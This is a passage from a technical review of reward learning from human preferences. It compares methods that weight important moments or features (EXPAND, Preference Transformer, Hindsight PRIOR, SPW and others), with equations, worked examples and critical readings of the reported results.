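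The program then makes several copies $f_1(s),\dots,f_g(s)$ of the screen, blurring everything outside the boxes to different degrees. (The printed formula blurs the inside, contrary to the text.) A second loss penalises any change in the estimates:

$$L_{\text{same}}=\frac1g\sum_{i=1}^{g}\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a}\big|Q(s,a)-Q(f_i(s),a)\big|$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible actions. The whole feedback loss is $L_{\text{label}}+0.1\,L_{\text{same}}$, with $L_{\text{label}}$ standing for the good and bad terms.

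An agent that ignored the screen entirely would satisfy $L_{\text{same}}$ perfectly. EXPAND prevents this by also applying the good and bad labels to the blurred copies, so the agent has to rank the action correctly from the marked objects alone. In an ablation, each use of the blurred copies helped on its own, and using both helped most.

Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on a small taxi game and four Atari games. The good and bad labels came from trained agents, and the boxes came from hand-written rules.

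| Task | Result with simulated feedback |
|---|---|
| Pixel-Taxi, Pong | Near-optimal play with 35% less experience and feedback |
| Enduro (overtaking cars) | A score of 60 after 80,000 steps, against 120,000 for an older method, DQN-TAMER |
| Asterix | Considerably higher score than DQN-TAMER |
| Montezuma's Revenge, first room | No gain over the same agent without boxes |

The program asked for feedback at fixed intervals, so learning from less experience also meant needing less feedback. The boxes were essential, because blurring or cropping whole screens at random didn't help and sometimes hurt.

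How the program used the boxes mattered just as much. Guan and colleagues also trained agents to make their saliency maps match the boxes, and these agents learned none of the five tasks. This is further evidence against methods that match saliency to marks, including the one Karalus proposed for time steps. EXPAND's results are more encouraging for predicting the choice from the marked steps alone.

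### What the boxes cost

Drawing boxes on every frame would be very slow, so in Enduro a program detected and tracked the cars and lanes, and the person only deselected the irrelevant ones. Each response also applied to all frames from 2 to 0.2 seconds before it.

In a trial with human feedback, each training run allowed at most 30 minutes of labelling. People gave an average of 2,405 good or bad labels without boxes and 2,026 with them, so each label took about 19% longer with boxes. EXPAND still scored significantly higher. The trial provides unusually direct evidence because it held human time constant instead of the number of queries. If the simulated saving of about a third in labels also held for people, EXPAND would need roughly a fifth less of their time for the same result.

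The trial covered one game, Enduro, with three runs per method. Enduro suits the interface well because cars and lanes are easy to detect and the same kinds of object stay relevant throughout. In a cluttered kitchen, people would have to draw and correct many more boxes by hand.

Eye tracking could make marking almost effortless. In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded where people looked while operating robot arms remotely, then trained the robot's policy to focus its visual attention on the same places. Average success on 18 real tasks rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. The policy copied demonstrated actions and learned no reward, which may be why matching attention worked here. Guan and colleagues suspect that their attention-matching agents failed because matching attention conflicted with the search for reward in an already unstable learning process. Collecting the gaze data took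 no effort beyond the demonstrations themselves, but the 12,000 demonstrations, at about 30 seconds each, took about 100 hours.

### Reasons as a second prediction task

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) returns to comparisons of clips, here from a simulator in which a vehicle drives off-road to a goal past obstacles. People choose the better of two clips and tick one or more reasons, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness".

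The reward model turns each step into a set of internal features. One output reads them to predict the step's reward. Another reads their average over the preferred clip and predicts which reasons the person ticked. The objective is

$$L=L_{\text{choices}}+0.2\,L_{\text{reasons}}+0.001\,L_{\text{smooth}}$$

where $L_{\text{reasons}}$ is a cross-entropy loss over the possible reasons, and $L_{\text{smooth}}$ penalises large rewards and sudden changes in reward from one step to the next. As in POLITE, the extra task can improve only the features that both outputs share. Ticking "safe clearance" doesn't directly raise the reward for clearance, whereas naming a feature in the system of Basu and colleagues changes the belief about that feature's weight.

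Nayak and colleagues collected 350 comparisons with reasons but don't state how many people gave them. They trained agents on the task's own reward plus the learned reward, which had a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. Three annotators then judged pairs of trajectories without knowing which agent had produced each one.

| Training objective | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred by annotators, 0.1 | Preferred by annotators, 0.2 |
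|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices and smoothing | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Reasons improved both measures compared with choices alone, with a large change in the annotators' verdicts. But smoothing did better than reasons in every column, and it needs no extra input from the person. Adding reasons to smoothing made little difference to the annotators' preferences, and it raised success at one weight but lowered it at the other. The vehicle still kept further from obstacles with all three terms than with any other objective, at both weights, which fits the "safe clearance" reason.

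The success rates are also less certain than they look. The averages and spreads are all consistent with only two trained agents per row, each tested 30 times. If so, reasons alone raised the number of successes at the lower weight from 40 to 44 out of 60. The baseline was also weak, since an agent trained on the task's reward without any human feedback succeeded 67.5% of the time in a separate test.

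Smoothing works surprisingly well, even though it spreads reward evenly over the clip while a highlight concentrates it on a few steps. Evenly spread rewards are probably about right for a drive where a good route builds up gradually, but smoothing would be a poor choice for a task whose success depends on a single grasp.

All four objectives used the same 350 comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasons would let people answer fewer.

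### Feedback types under matched conditions

A fair test would give feature marks, time marks and plain choices to the same learner on the same tasks. The six-way comparison by Metz and colleagues isn't such a test, because its "descriptive" feedback contains average true rewards, which are far more precise than what a person provides by naming speed as the reason for a choice.

Metz and colleagues tried something closer to a feature mark. They used Integrated Gradients, the method behind Karalus's simulated marks, to find which features drove a trained agent's estimates of future reward. The results were noisy and looked much the same from state to state, so they dropped the idea. This casts some doubt on simulated marks made this way, though Karalus used them to pick out steps rather than features.

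They also found that a learned reward's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted how well an agent trained on it would perform. In the Humanoid task, agents came close to expert level with rewards that correlated only weakly with the true one. Experiments with feature marks should therefore test the resulting behaviour, as Basu and colleagues did, and not just the accuracy of the learned weights.

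### When a feature is more informative than a moment

Naming a feature is most useful when several features change together at the decisive moment, as size and colour do with the boxes. Outlining a region of the image wouldn't help there, because the region would include both size and colour. Feature marks also suit qualities that build up over a whole clip, such as distance covered.

Time marks, such as PREDILECT's highlights, are more informative when a feature matters only in certain situations, because they preserve the context. A passenger who names speed as the problem may mean only the speed on one bend, but a program that gives speed a fixed weight would slow the car down everywhere.

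Naming a feature can also direct a person's attention before they choose. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people taught a simulated robot arm to carry coffee. When the robot first named the feature it was unsure about, such as the distance to a laptop, ten comparisons produced a significantly better reward and people reported a lower workload. The robot always named the right feature in this study, but a real system might not.

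In simulations where people attended only to one named feature, the reward improved quickly and then got worse as comparisons accumulated, because their answers showed how to treat that feature but not how to balance it against the others. Some participants felt this, and one was unsure how much priority to give the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot becomes more certain. Some improvement is possible without telling the person anything. The simulated robot started from demonstrations that taught some features poorly. When the program discarded what the demonstrations implied about those features and assumed that irrelevant features hardly mattered, the robot earned on average 13% more reward after five queries than with the standard method. Merker and colleagues attribute much of this gain to discarding the misleading evidence.

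### When the decisive feature isn't on the list

Like PREDILECT, the systems that ask for features or reasons depend on the designers' list. Suppose a passenger rejects a trajectory because the car brakes late, and the car also happens to drive faster in it. None of the seven features in the driving study describes late braking. If the passenger has to name one, "speed" is the obvious choice, and the program then assigns a high probability to the passenger wanting a slower car. The extra question makes it learn the wrong reward faster. A time mark on the braking would still pick out the right steps, and a reward model that takes speeds and distances directly as input could learn from it.

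Skipping the question avoids the worst of this, but a skip is ambiguous. Basu and colleagues take it to mean that all features contributed about equally. An answer such as "none of these" would take no more time and would show the designers that the list is missing something. For some preferences, though, no list would be long enough. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size as such.

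*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) lets a robot add to its own list of features. When a person pushes the arm away from a laptop, the program checks whether any weighting of the known features would explain the push. If none does, it asks the person to teach the missing feature. An earlier paper on these checks, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), warns that wrong features may fit the person's input fairly well, so that the robot treats the remaining mismatch as noise. One example is therefore not enough to reveal that a feature is missing.

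To teach the feature, the person moves the arm from a state where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to one where it is weak. Every earlier state on the path should score higher than every later one, so a path of 20 states yields 190 ordered pairs. Distances are easy to teach this way, but Bobu and colleagues expect more trouble with features such as slowing down near objects. The passenger who disliked late braking would have to teach a similar feature.

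## Important moments inferred from a model's attention: Preference Transformer and Hindsight PRIOR

Marking steps, typing reasons or teaching a feature takes a person more work per query than choosing between two clips. Some researchers therefore ask only for the choice and have a program infer which moments mattered.

Preference Transformer and Hindsight PRIOR get their highlights from attention, a mechanism in transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. Attention gives each item in a sequence a positive weight. The weights add up to 1, and the network combines the items in those proportions.

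### A weighted sum of rewards

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, drop two assumptions of the standard method: that a step's reward depends only on the current state and action, and that every step counts equally. They score a clip of $H$ steps by

$$R_A=\sum_{t=1}^{H}w_t\,\hat r_t$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the importance weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip, including later steps. A transformer first summarises the clip up to each step. A final attention layer turns each summary into a reward and two vectors, a query $q_t$ and a key $k_t$, and computes

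$$w_t=\frac1H\sum_{i=1}^{H}\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_t}}{\sum_{t'}e^{q_i\cdot k_{t'}}}$$

Training puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and minimises the usual loss on the person's choices. One comparison now pushes the reward of step $t$ by $w_t(1-P)$ instead of $1-P$. Suppose step 31, where the fast-moving arm in the earlier example grasps the cup, has half of the total weight. The push on "grasp" is then half as large as the push on "fast", rather than a fiftieth as large.

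But the model learns the attention weights from the same preferences as the rewards. If there were only one query vector, raising step $t$'s attention score $q\cdot k_t$ slightly would change $R_A$ at a rate of $w_t(\hat r_t-R_A)$. Training therefore shifts weight towards steps with above-average predicted reward in the preferred clip, and towards steps with below-average predicted reward in the rejected clip. While the predicted rewards are nearly equal, there is almost no training signal for the weights. If the model learns to reward speed before it learns to reward grasping, the weights will at first favour the fast steps and reinforce the mistake.

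Kim and colleagues also discard the weights before training the agent, and use $\hat r_t$ alone as its reward. Suppose the grasp has a weight of 0.9, the other 49 steps share the remaining 0.1, and every step has a reward of 0.5. The grasp then accounts for 90% of the clip's score, but the agent gets the same reward for it as for any other step. Kim and colleagues suggest, as future work, using the weights in the agent's training.

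Such models are still weak at assigning rewards to single steps. Taranovic and colleagues measured how closely trained policies match an expert policy in ranking the actions in a clip by likelihood. The rank correlation was 0.22 for policies that learned from whole clips and 0.05 for policies that learned one step at a time.

### Human choices on twelve tasks

Kim and colleagues gave all the human answers themselves. They compared pairs of three-second clips, each 100 steps long, from existing recordings of a four-legged robot in a maze, hopping and walking robots, and a robot arm. Each task had between 100 and 1,000 comparisons. They then trained an agent on the recordings and the learned reward, with eight runs per method.

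*Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) later reran the plain reward model on eight of these tasks with the same human answers. It reports five runs per task, with more careful tuning and training on random shorter pieces of each clip. Each row of the table averages scores over four tasks.

| Tasks | Plain model | Model with history, equal weights | Preference Transformer | Plain model, retuned | True reward |
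|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.3 | not tested | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 87.8 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 79.7 | 78.6 |

Preference Transformer clearly beat the original baselines in the maze and in hopping and walking. But the retuned plain model beat it on five of the eight tasks, and on average in both groups. Outside the maze, the transformer probably seemed better mostly because the baseline was weak.

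In the maze the gain was large, but the importance weights may have contributed little to it. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a scripted teacher that adds up the true rewards, weighting every step equally. No step had special weight in this teacher's choices, yet Preference Transformer still averaged 50.0 in the maze, against 26.3 for the plain model. They attribute this success to its use of history. The model with history and equal weights reached 39.0 in the same test, but it used an older kind of network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the importance weights. Comparing Preference Transformer with a transformer that had history and fixed equal weights would have isolated it.

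History evidently helped with another task, in which a one-legged robot learned a double backflip from 300 human comparisons. A reward for two rotations has to depend on how many times the robot has already rotated, and an agent trained with the plain model failed to learn the double backflip.

All the methods received the same answers, so these experiments don't show how many comparisons the transformer saved. The reported time people spent answering is doubtful. Kim and colleagues say that most tasks took at most ten minutes, including some with 500 comparisons. That is at most 1.2 seconds per comparison of two three-second clips, which is possible only if the clips ran at well over twice their normal speed.

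Other researchers still use these human answers as a benchmark. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a score of 109 on one hopping task, compared with 69 for Preference Transformer, but lower scores than Preference Transformer on both walking tasks. *PrefMoE* (2026) names a different transformer, PrefMMT, as the best current reward model that processes whole sequences.

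### What the weights picked out

Kim and colleagues plotted the weights along two clips from the large maze. The weights rose sharply when the robot turned right towards its goal in the successful clip, and rose when it flipped onto its back in the failed one. The predicted reward instead climbed as the robot approached the goal and stayed low while it struggled in a corner.

Both moments fit the rules for judging the clips, which required judges to mark down a robot that had fallen or was heading away from the goal. The scripted teacher missed such things and once preferred an overturned robot because it was closer to the goal. Still, two plots and some videos are weak evidence. The judges could have marked the moments that decided their choices and measured how often the weights matched those moments. This would have taken little extra work because the judges were the researchers.

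### Hindsight PRIOR: sharing out the return

Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, get their weights from a separate network trained without the person's choices. This network is a world model, which learns from the agent's recorded experience to predict the next state from previous states and actions. They assume that the steps most useful for predicting what comes next are also the ones that influence a person's judgement.

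The program feeds a clip of $T$ steps to the world model and takes the attention weights behind its last prediction. For each step, it adds the weight on the state to the weight on the action and averages over the network's layers, which gives an importance $\alpha_t$. Next, it adds up the reward model's scores to get the clip's predicted return, $\hat G=\sum_t\hat r_t$. Each step's target is its share of this return, $\alpha_t\hat G$, and an auxiliary loss pulls the scores towards the targets:

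$$L=L_{\text{choices}}+\lambda\,\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat r_t-\alpha_t\hat G\big)^2$$

Verma and Metcalf set $\lambda$ to 5 or 1,000, depending on the set of tasks, to bring the two losses to a similar scale. The reward model can be any network. The agent trains on that model's scores as usual, so the importances affect the agent's reward.

This example uses an invented clip of a robot opening a drawer, with $\lambda=5$. It holds the targets fixed during the update and moves each score by a tenth of its push.

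| | Reach | Grip | Pull | Wait | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Importance $\alpha_t$ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Target | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Push from the auxiliary loss | −0.50 | +1.00 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| New predicted reward | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.375 | 0.175 | 1.00 |
| Target if the return were −1 | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.10 | −1.00 |

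The auxiliary loss raises the predicted reward at some steps and lowers it at others by the same total amount, so the clip's total reward and the predicted choice don't change. In this respect, it complements the comparison loss well.

As the bottom row shows, all the targets in a clip have the same sign as its return, because importances can't be negative. If a robot walks well but stumbles once, and the stumble strongly affects where it goes next, the stumble gets the largest positive target. Unlike PREDILECT's negative highlights, this loss can't represent an objection to part of a preferred clip.

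### Results on nine simulated tasks

Verma and Metcalf tested the method on six robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and three locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, two standard collections of simulated tasks. They added it to PEBBLE, the system that Karalus also built on. A simulated teacher compared 50-step clips and always chose the one with the higher true reward. On each task, every method got the same number of comparisons, which ranged from 400 to 10,000 on Meta-World and was either 100 or 1,000 on DeepMind Control.

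The baselines were PEBBLE and three extensions of it. SURF labels additional pairs automatically, RUNE has the agent explore where the reward model is uncertain, and MRN trains the reward model using information about how well the agent is learning. The scores below compare each agent with one trained on the true reward. They are averaged over all of training and five runs, so early learning counts as well as final performance.

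| | Hindsight PRIOR | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| DeepMind Control | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Verma and Metcalf describe this as recovering 20% more reward on Meta-World and 15% more on DeepMind Control. Those figures match the gains over the average of the four baselines; the gains over the best baseline are 18% and 7%. SURF did better on one locomotion task, walking on two legs, where it scored 0.66 to Hindsight PRIOR's 0.60.

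Hindsight PRIOR reports significant differences from every baseline on both Meta-World's robot-arm tasks and DeepMind Control's locomotion tasks. However, its p-values fit eight pairs of scores on Meta-World, where it lists six tasks, and nine pairs on DeepMind Control, where it lists three. A paired test on the published task averages gives p-values below 0.02 against all four baselines on Meta-World, but none below 0.05 on DeepMind Control. The evidence is therefore fairly solid for robot arms but weak for locomotion.

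The method also seems to save comparisons. Verma and Metcalf say that it reached 80% success on Meta-World with as little as half the feedback. In the door-opening task, it reached full success after about 350,000 training steps, compared with about 550,000 for the baselines. The number of comparisons this saved depends on the feedback schedule, which delivered a batch every 5,000 steps. Budgets of 4,000 or 10,000 comparisons lasted for a million steps, so the agent needed about a third fewer comparisons. Budgets of 400 and 2,000 ran out after 200,000 and 400,000 steps respectively, so any training steps saved after that reduced only simulator time.

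A person who takes four seconds per comparison would need about eleven hours to make 10,000 comparisons, so cutting the number by a third would save almost four hours. But the teacher in these experiments was always a program. On a window-opening task, the researchers made the program give some wrong answers, and Hindsight PRIOR performed better with 20% errors than PEBBLE did with none.

### How much the attention contributes

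To test whether the attention matters, Verma and Metcalf replaced it with equal shares, so that every step's target was the clip's average reward. This did little better than PEBBLE. They also trained the reward model to represent states as similar when they had similar rewards and futures, which helped somewhat, but less than the attention did. So the improvement doesn't come only from smoothing the reward or from knowing how the environment behaves.

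But another variant suggests that the method can work without singling out a few decisive moments. Verma and Metcalf meant to sharpen the attention by rescaling the importances to run from 0 to 1 and then applying a softmax, which turns them back into shares. This formula limits the largest share to 2.7 times the smallest. Even if all the attention fell on one step in a 50-step clip, that step would get only 5.3% of the return, compared with 2% under equal shares. In the drawer example, the formula cuts the share for gripping from 50% to 43%. The variant performed about as well as the original, so giving some steps modestly larger shares is apparently enough.

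Adding SURF to Hindsight PRIOR brought no real improvement, and clips of 200 steps worked about as well as clips of 50.

When Verma and Metcalf made $\lambda$ so large that the auxiliary loss far outweighed the choices, the reward model failed to learn the preference at all. They conclude that the targets aren't specific to the task. But the loss would cause this failure even if the importances were perfect. It is zero whenever the scores are proportional to the importances, whether the scores are positive, negative or all zero, so it contains no information about which clip is better. The experiment therefore shows that the choices are necessary, but it can't show whether the world model picked the right steps.

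### Do predictive states matter to people?

In a clip from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a character jumps from a platform to a rope, and the world model attended to the launch point. A viewer could reasonably credit the launch for the successful jump. This kind of attention might also pick out the steering error on the icy road, which a viewer might miss.

In theory, though, the world model's attention could miss the steps that matter. In the nine tasks, the model receives the simulator's internal state, so the last state and action should nearly determine the next state. A perfect predictor could put all its attention on the last step, and the last step of every clip would then get the whole return, whatever had happened before. The trained model evidently didn't do this, but predicting the next state didn't require its attention to follow what mattered for the task. Earlier frames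 are more useful in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a single picture doesn't show which way the character is moving.

People also care about events with few consequences. If a robot brushes against someone's sleeve and carries on, a person watching the clip may remember little else. But the robot's later movements may be exactly the same as they would have been without the contact, so a world model could predict them without using that moment.

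Verma and Metcalf could easily have tested part of the assumption by checking whether steps with high attention contributed more to the simulated teacher's choices. The teacher adds up the true rewards, so each step's contribution is known exactly. They report instead that they inspected examples and found a significant overlap between the states important for prediction and those important for the task. They acknowledge that different people may find different states important, and they plan to compare the world model's attention with what people focus on.

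Research on eye movements offers only indirect support. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) reports that game-playing agents' attention generally became more like people's as the agents trained. In *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020), a trained agent's attention in Breakout covered more of the screen than people looked at. Both results are about where in an image agents attend when playing a game. A network could match a player's gaze in every frame without showing which frame decides a viewer's judgement.

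### Importance learned from the choices

An earlier version of the method tried to include the teacher's judgement. Verma and Metcalf (2022), in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, combined a world model's attention with a second set of weights, which measured how strongly each step affected a classifier's prediction of the teacher's choice. The classifier took both clips as input because a clip may win only because something bad happened in the other one. The method also described states in terms a person would understand, such as "at the top edge".

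On an 8×8 grid with a simulated teacher, this system found a good reward and a path to the goal with 40 comparisons, while PEBBLE needed 96. But PEBBLE's main mistake with 40 comparisons was making all the rewards positive, which gave the agent no reason to hurry to the goal. When Verma and Metcalf forced all rewards to be negative, both methods found the best path. The newer system's rewards were still closer to the true ones, but most of the reduction in comparisons seems to have come from the overall level of the reward. Neither the comparisons nor the two added losses determine that level.

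*Learning state importance for preference-based reinforcement learning* (Zhang and Kashima, 2023) learns importance from the choices alone, without attention or a world model. Its reward for a state is $\hat r(s)=w(s)\,\theta^\top e(s)$, where $e(s)$ is a list of features that the network computes, $\theta$ is a list of learned coefficients, and $w(s)$ is the state's importance. The agent's reward includes the importance, unlike in Preference Transformer. One penalty keeps most importances near zero, and another keeps those of neighbouring steps similar, because a decisive event usually lasts for several steps.

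Zhang and Kashima tested the method on 17 sets of recordings from video games and simulated robots, with 5,000 simulated comparisons each. On ten of the sets, agents using the method scored higher than agents using a plain reward model, often by small margins. Zhang and Kashima mainly wanted to explain the reward, and they suspect that their assumption of a few critical states fits poorly when the true reward arrives at every step.

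To test the importances, they removed the highest-ranked steps from expert recordings of four robots and trained agents to imitate what was left. For three of the robots, removing the top 10% of steps hurt performance badly, while removing 40% at random had no effect. Removing random stretches would have been a fairer control, because neighbouring steps have similar importances. The ranking therefore tends to remove whole stretches of a movement, while random removal leaves similar steps close by.

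Zhang and Kashima also looked at the state the program rated most important in each of 60 clips from BeamRider, a game about shooting enemy spacecraft. They judged about three quarters of these states to be critical, such as an approaching enemy or the loss of the player's ship. The rest showed empty space, a missile fired at nothing, or a flickering screen. The screen also flickers when a ship is destroyed, so the program had picked out the flicker instead of the destruction itself. A person marking the same clips would probably not have made that error.

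## Moments weighted by their likeness to an expert demonstration: Search-Based Preference Weighting

A program that learns which steps matter from choices alone can learn the wrong cue, as with the flickering screen in BeamRider. Search-Based Preference Weighting (SPW), a method from Gao and colleagues, also uses a recording of an expert doing the task. It gives more weight to steps that closely resemble something the expert did. The person still only chooses between clips, but someone has to demonstrate the task once.

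### Flat rewards within a clip

Gao and colleagues designed SPW to fix the nearly flat scores that a plain reward model gives along a clip. They measured the flatness in a task where a robot unplugs a peg. On a scale from 0 to 1, more than 40% of steps have a true reward below 0.05 and only a few have a high reward, but the plain model scores most steps between 0.4 and 0.5. SPW's distribution of rewards is closer to the true one, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.48, compared with 4.46 for the plain model.

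A distribution doesn't show whether the right steps get the high rewards, since shuffling the rewards among the steps would leave the divergence unchanged. Plots of single clips give some evidence on this, though they cover very few clips. SPW's curve follows the true reward closely, while Preference Transformer's varies more than the plain model's but is still far from the true reward. Gao and colleagues attribute this gap to Preference Transformer learning its weights only from judgements of whole clips.

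### From distances to weights

For each step of a compared clip, the program finds the most similar state-action pair in the demonstration and records the distance $d_t$ between them. This is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. A softmax then turns the distances into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_t=\frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{-d_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the closest steps. As in Preference Transformer, the weighted sum of the steps' rewards goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, so the gradient from a comparison on each step's reward has size $w_t(1-P)$.

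Here is an invented clip in which a robot picks up the lid of a box and drops it. The pushes assume that $P=0.5$.

| | Approach | Grip | Carry | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest expert step | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Weight at $\tau=0.7$ | 0.176 | 0.477 | 0.311 | 0.036 |
| Weight at $\tau=2$ | 0.237 | 0.336 | 0.290 | 0.137 |
| Size of push at $\tau=0.7$ | 0.088 | 0.239 | 0.155 | 0.018 |
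| Size of push at $\tau=2$ | 0.119 | 0.168 | 0.145 | 0.068 |
| Size of push, plain comparison | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The grip gets 13 times the weight of the drop at the lower temperature and about 2.5 times at the higher one. Unlike Preference Transformer's weights, these are fixed before the reward model starts training, so they can't reinforce its early mistakes.

The weights depend only on the differences between the steps' distances from the demonstration, so they would stay the same if every step in the clip were 5 units further away. The demonstration therefore determines how much each step in a clip counts, but the information about which clip is better still comes from the person's choice.

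Weights that add up to 1 also turn the clip's score from a sum into an average, which may itself make the rewards less flat. Suppose a tanh keeps each step's reward between −1 and 1, as in many of these systems. The scores of two clips then differ by at most 2, so $P$ can't exceed 0.88 and the push is always at least 0.12 times the weight. In the earlier example with 50-step sums, $1-P$ fell to 0.007 after a single update, even though the rewards had barely changed. Gao and colleagues say that SPW becomes the plain model at an infinite temperature, but strictly it becomes a version that averages. If they used the ordinary sum for that setting, their comparison mixes the effect of the weights with that of averaging.

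### Who gets the blame for a bad moment

A dropped lid resembles nothing in a successful demonstration, so it gets almost no weight, even if it is the only reason the person rejected the clip. Most of the blame for the rejection then goes to the steps that the robot performed well.

Suppose the person prefers another clip, in which the robot approaches, grips and carries the lid in the same way and then closes the box. The closing step is a distance of 0.3 from the nearest expert step. The table shows the net push on each kind of step after this one comparison, with $\tau=0.7$ and $P=0.5$.

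| | Approach | Grip | Carry | Close | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| SPW | −0.024 | −0.065 | −0.043 | +0.150 | −0.018 |

The plain comparison gets this case exactly right because the steps that the clips share cancel out. With SPW they don't cancel, because the drop gets so little weight that the good steps have larger weights in the rejected clip than in the preferred one. As a result, the reward for gripping falls more than three times as much as the reward for dropping. Other comparisons would correct some of this, such as one where a clip with a grip is preferred to a clip without one.

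Gao and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to argue that people judge experiences by a few salient moments. Those moments can be bad ones, which SPW may miss because it gives little weight to steps unlike the expert's. SPW is probably safer in tasks like unplugging the peg, where a few steps have high rewards and most have almost none. Ignoring a step unlike the expert's does little harm there, since its reward should be near zero anyway. The robot in PREDILECT's corridor would be a harder test, since a viewer might reject a clip for one near miss.

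Likeness to the expert can also mark moments that don't matter. If a robot arm starts every attempt from the same position, its first steps will resemble the demonstration's first steps however badly the attempt goes.

### Success rates on eight tasks

Gao and colleagues tested SPW on eight robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, with 100 or 200 comparisons and one demonstration. Every agent learned only from existing recordings, which came from *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024). That paper also introduced LiRE, the strongest competing method that uses no demonstration. LiRE sorts clips into ranked lists by comparing each new clip with a few already in a list. It then infers how the new clip compares with the rest of that list, which yields about 11 pairs for every answer. LiRE also replaces the exponentials of summed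 rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula with the sums themselves.

The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Plain, 100 | LiRE, 100 | SPW, 100 | Plain, 200 | LiRE, 200 | SPW, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-close | 1.6 | 16.8 | 46.8 | 2.0 | 25.6 | 41.2 |
| Peg-unplug | 32.8 | 34.8 | 45.2 | 28.4 | 39.6 | 63.2 |
| Sweep | 40.4 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 74.8 |
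| Sweep-into | 32.4 | 54.8 | 57.6 | 24.8 | 56.0 | 48.4 or 64.4 |
| Handle-pull | 30.0 | 61.2 | 50.4 | 27.4 | 65.4 | 59.0 |
| Dial-turn | 34.0 | 44.8 | 46.4 | 44.0 | 50.4 | 48.4 |
| Drawer-open | 93.3 | 80.0 | 99.3 | 94.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Lever-pull | 98.0 | 94.8 | 98.4 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 98.4 |
| Average | 45.3 | 54.2 | 61.8 | 42.5 | 56.1 | 66.7 or 68.7 |

Gao and colleagues report two different figures for SPW on sweep-into with 200 labels. If the lower figure is correct, LiRE scores highest on that task. LiRE also scores highest on handle-pull at both label counts and on dial-turn with 200 labels.

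The gain on box-close is too large to be chance. Many of the other gains are less certain because success rates often varied by 10 to 15 points from run to run. SPW clearly beats the plain model on box-close, sweep-into and handle-pull with 100 labels, and also on peg-unplug and sweep with 200. Preference Transformer, which learns its weights from the choices alone, averaged 43% with 100 labels and 50% with 200, so those weights helped much less, if at all.

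The plain model already succeeded 98% of the time on lever-pull, which left little room for improvement. Choi and colleagues' plain model succeeded only 51% of the time on the same task with 500 labels, so scores from the two papers aren't closely comparable.

SPW saves a substantial number of queries. With 100 labels, it did much better on average than the plain model did with 200. The size of the saving is hard to estimate because the plain model didn't improve at all between 100 and 200 labels. On box-close, Choi and colleagues' plain model reached only 17% with 1,000 labels.

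Comparing SPW with LiRE gives a rough idea of how many labels the demonstrations can replace. Choi and colleagues report 52% for LiRE on box-close with 500 labels, close to SPW's 47% with 100. At four seconds per answer, the 400 extra labels would take 27 minutes. Someone who can already operate the robot could probably demonstrate how to close a box in much less time, but the demonstrations in these experiments came from a policy that had already learned the task. With 1,000 labels, LiRE reached 89%, nearly as good as the 93% that an agent achieved with the true reward.

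Gao and colleagues also collected 200 comparisons from experienced annotators on each of two tasks. SPW succeeded 56% of the time on box-close and 70% on sweep-into, compared with 19% and 39% for Preference Transformer. Gao and colleagues suggest that a few key states drive people's choices and that SPW finds those states. That may be true, but they don't report how the plain model performed with human labels, and they didn't ask the annotators which moments mattered.

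### Better weighting or extra information?

SPW knows something that the plain model doesn't, namely what success looks like, and any method with a demonstration might do better for that reason alone. Gao and colleagues tested several other ways of using the same demonstration. The simplest is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions. Another comes from Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *SEABO*, the source of SPW's nearest-neighbour search. It uses likeness to the expert directly as the reward:

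$$r=\alpha\,e^{-\beta d/|\mathcal A|}$$

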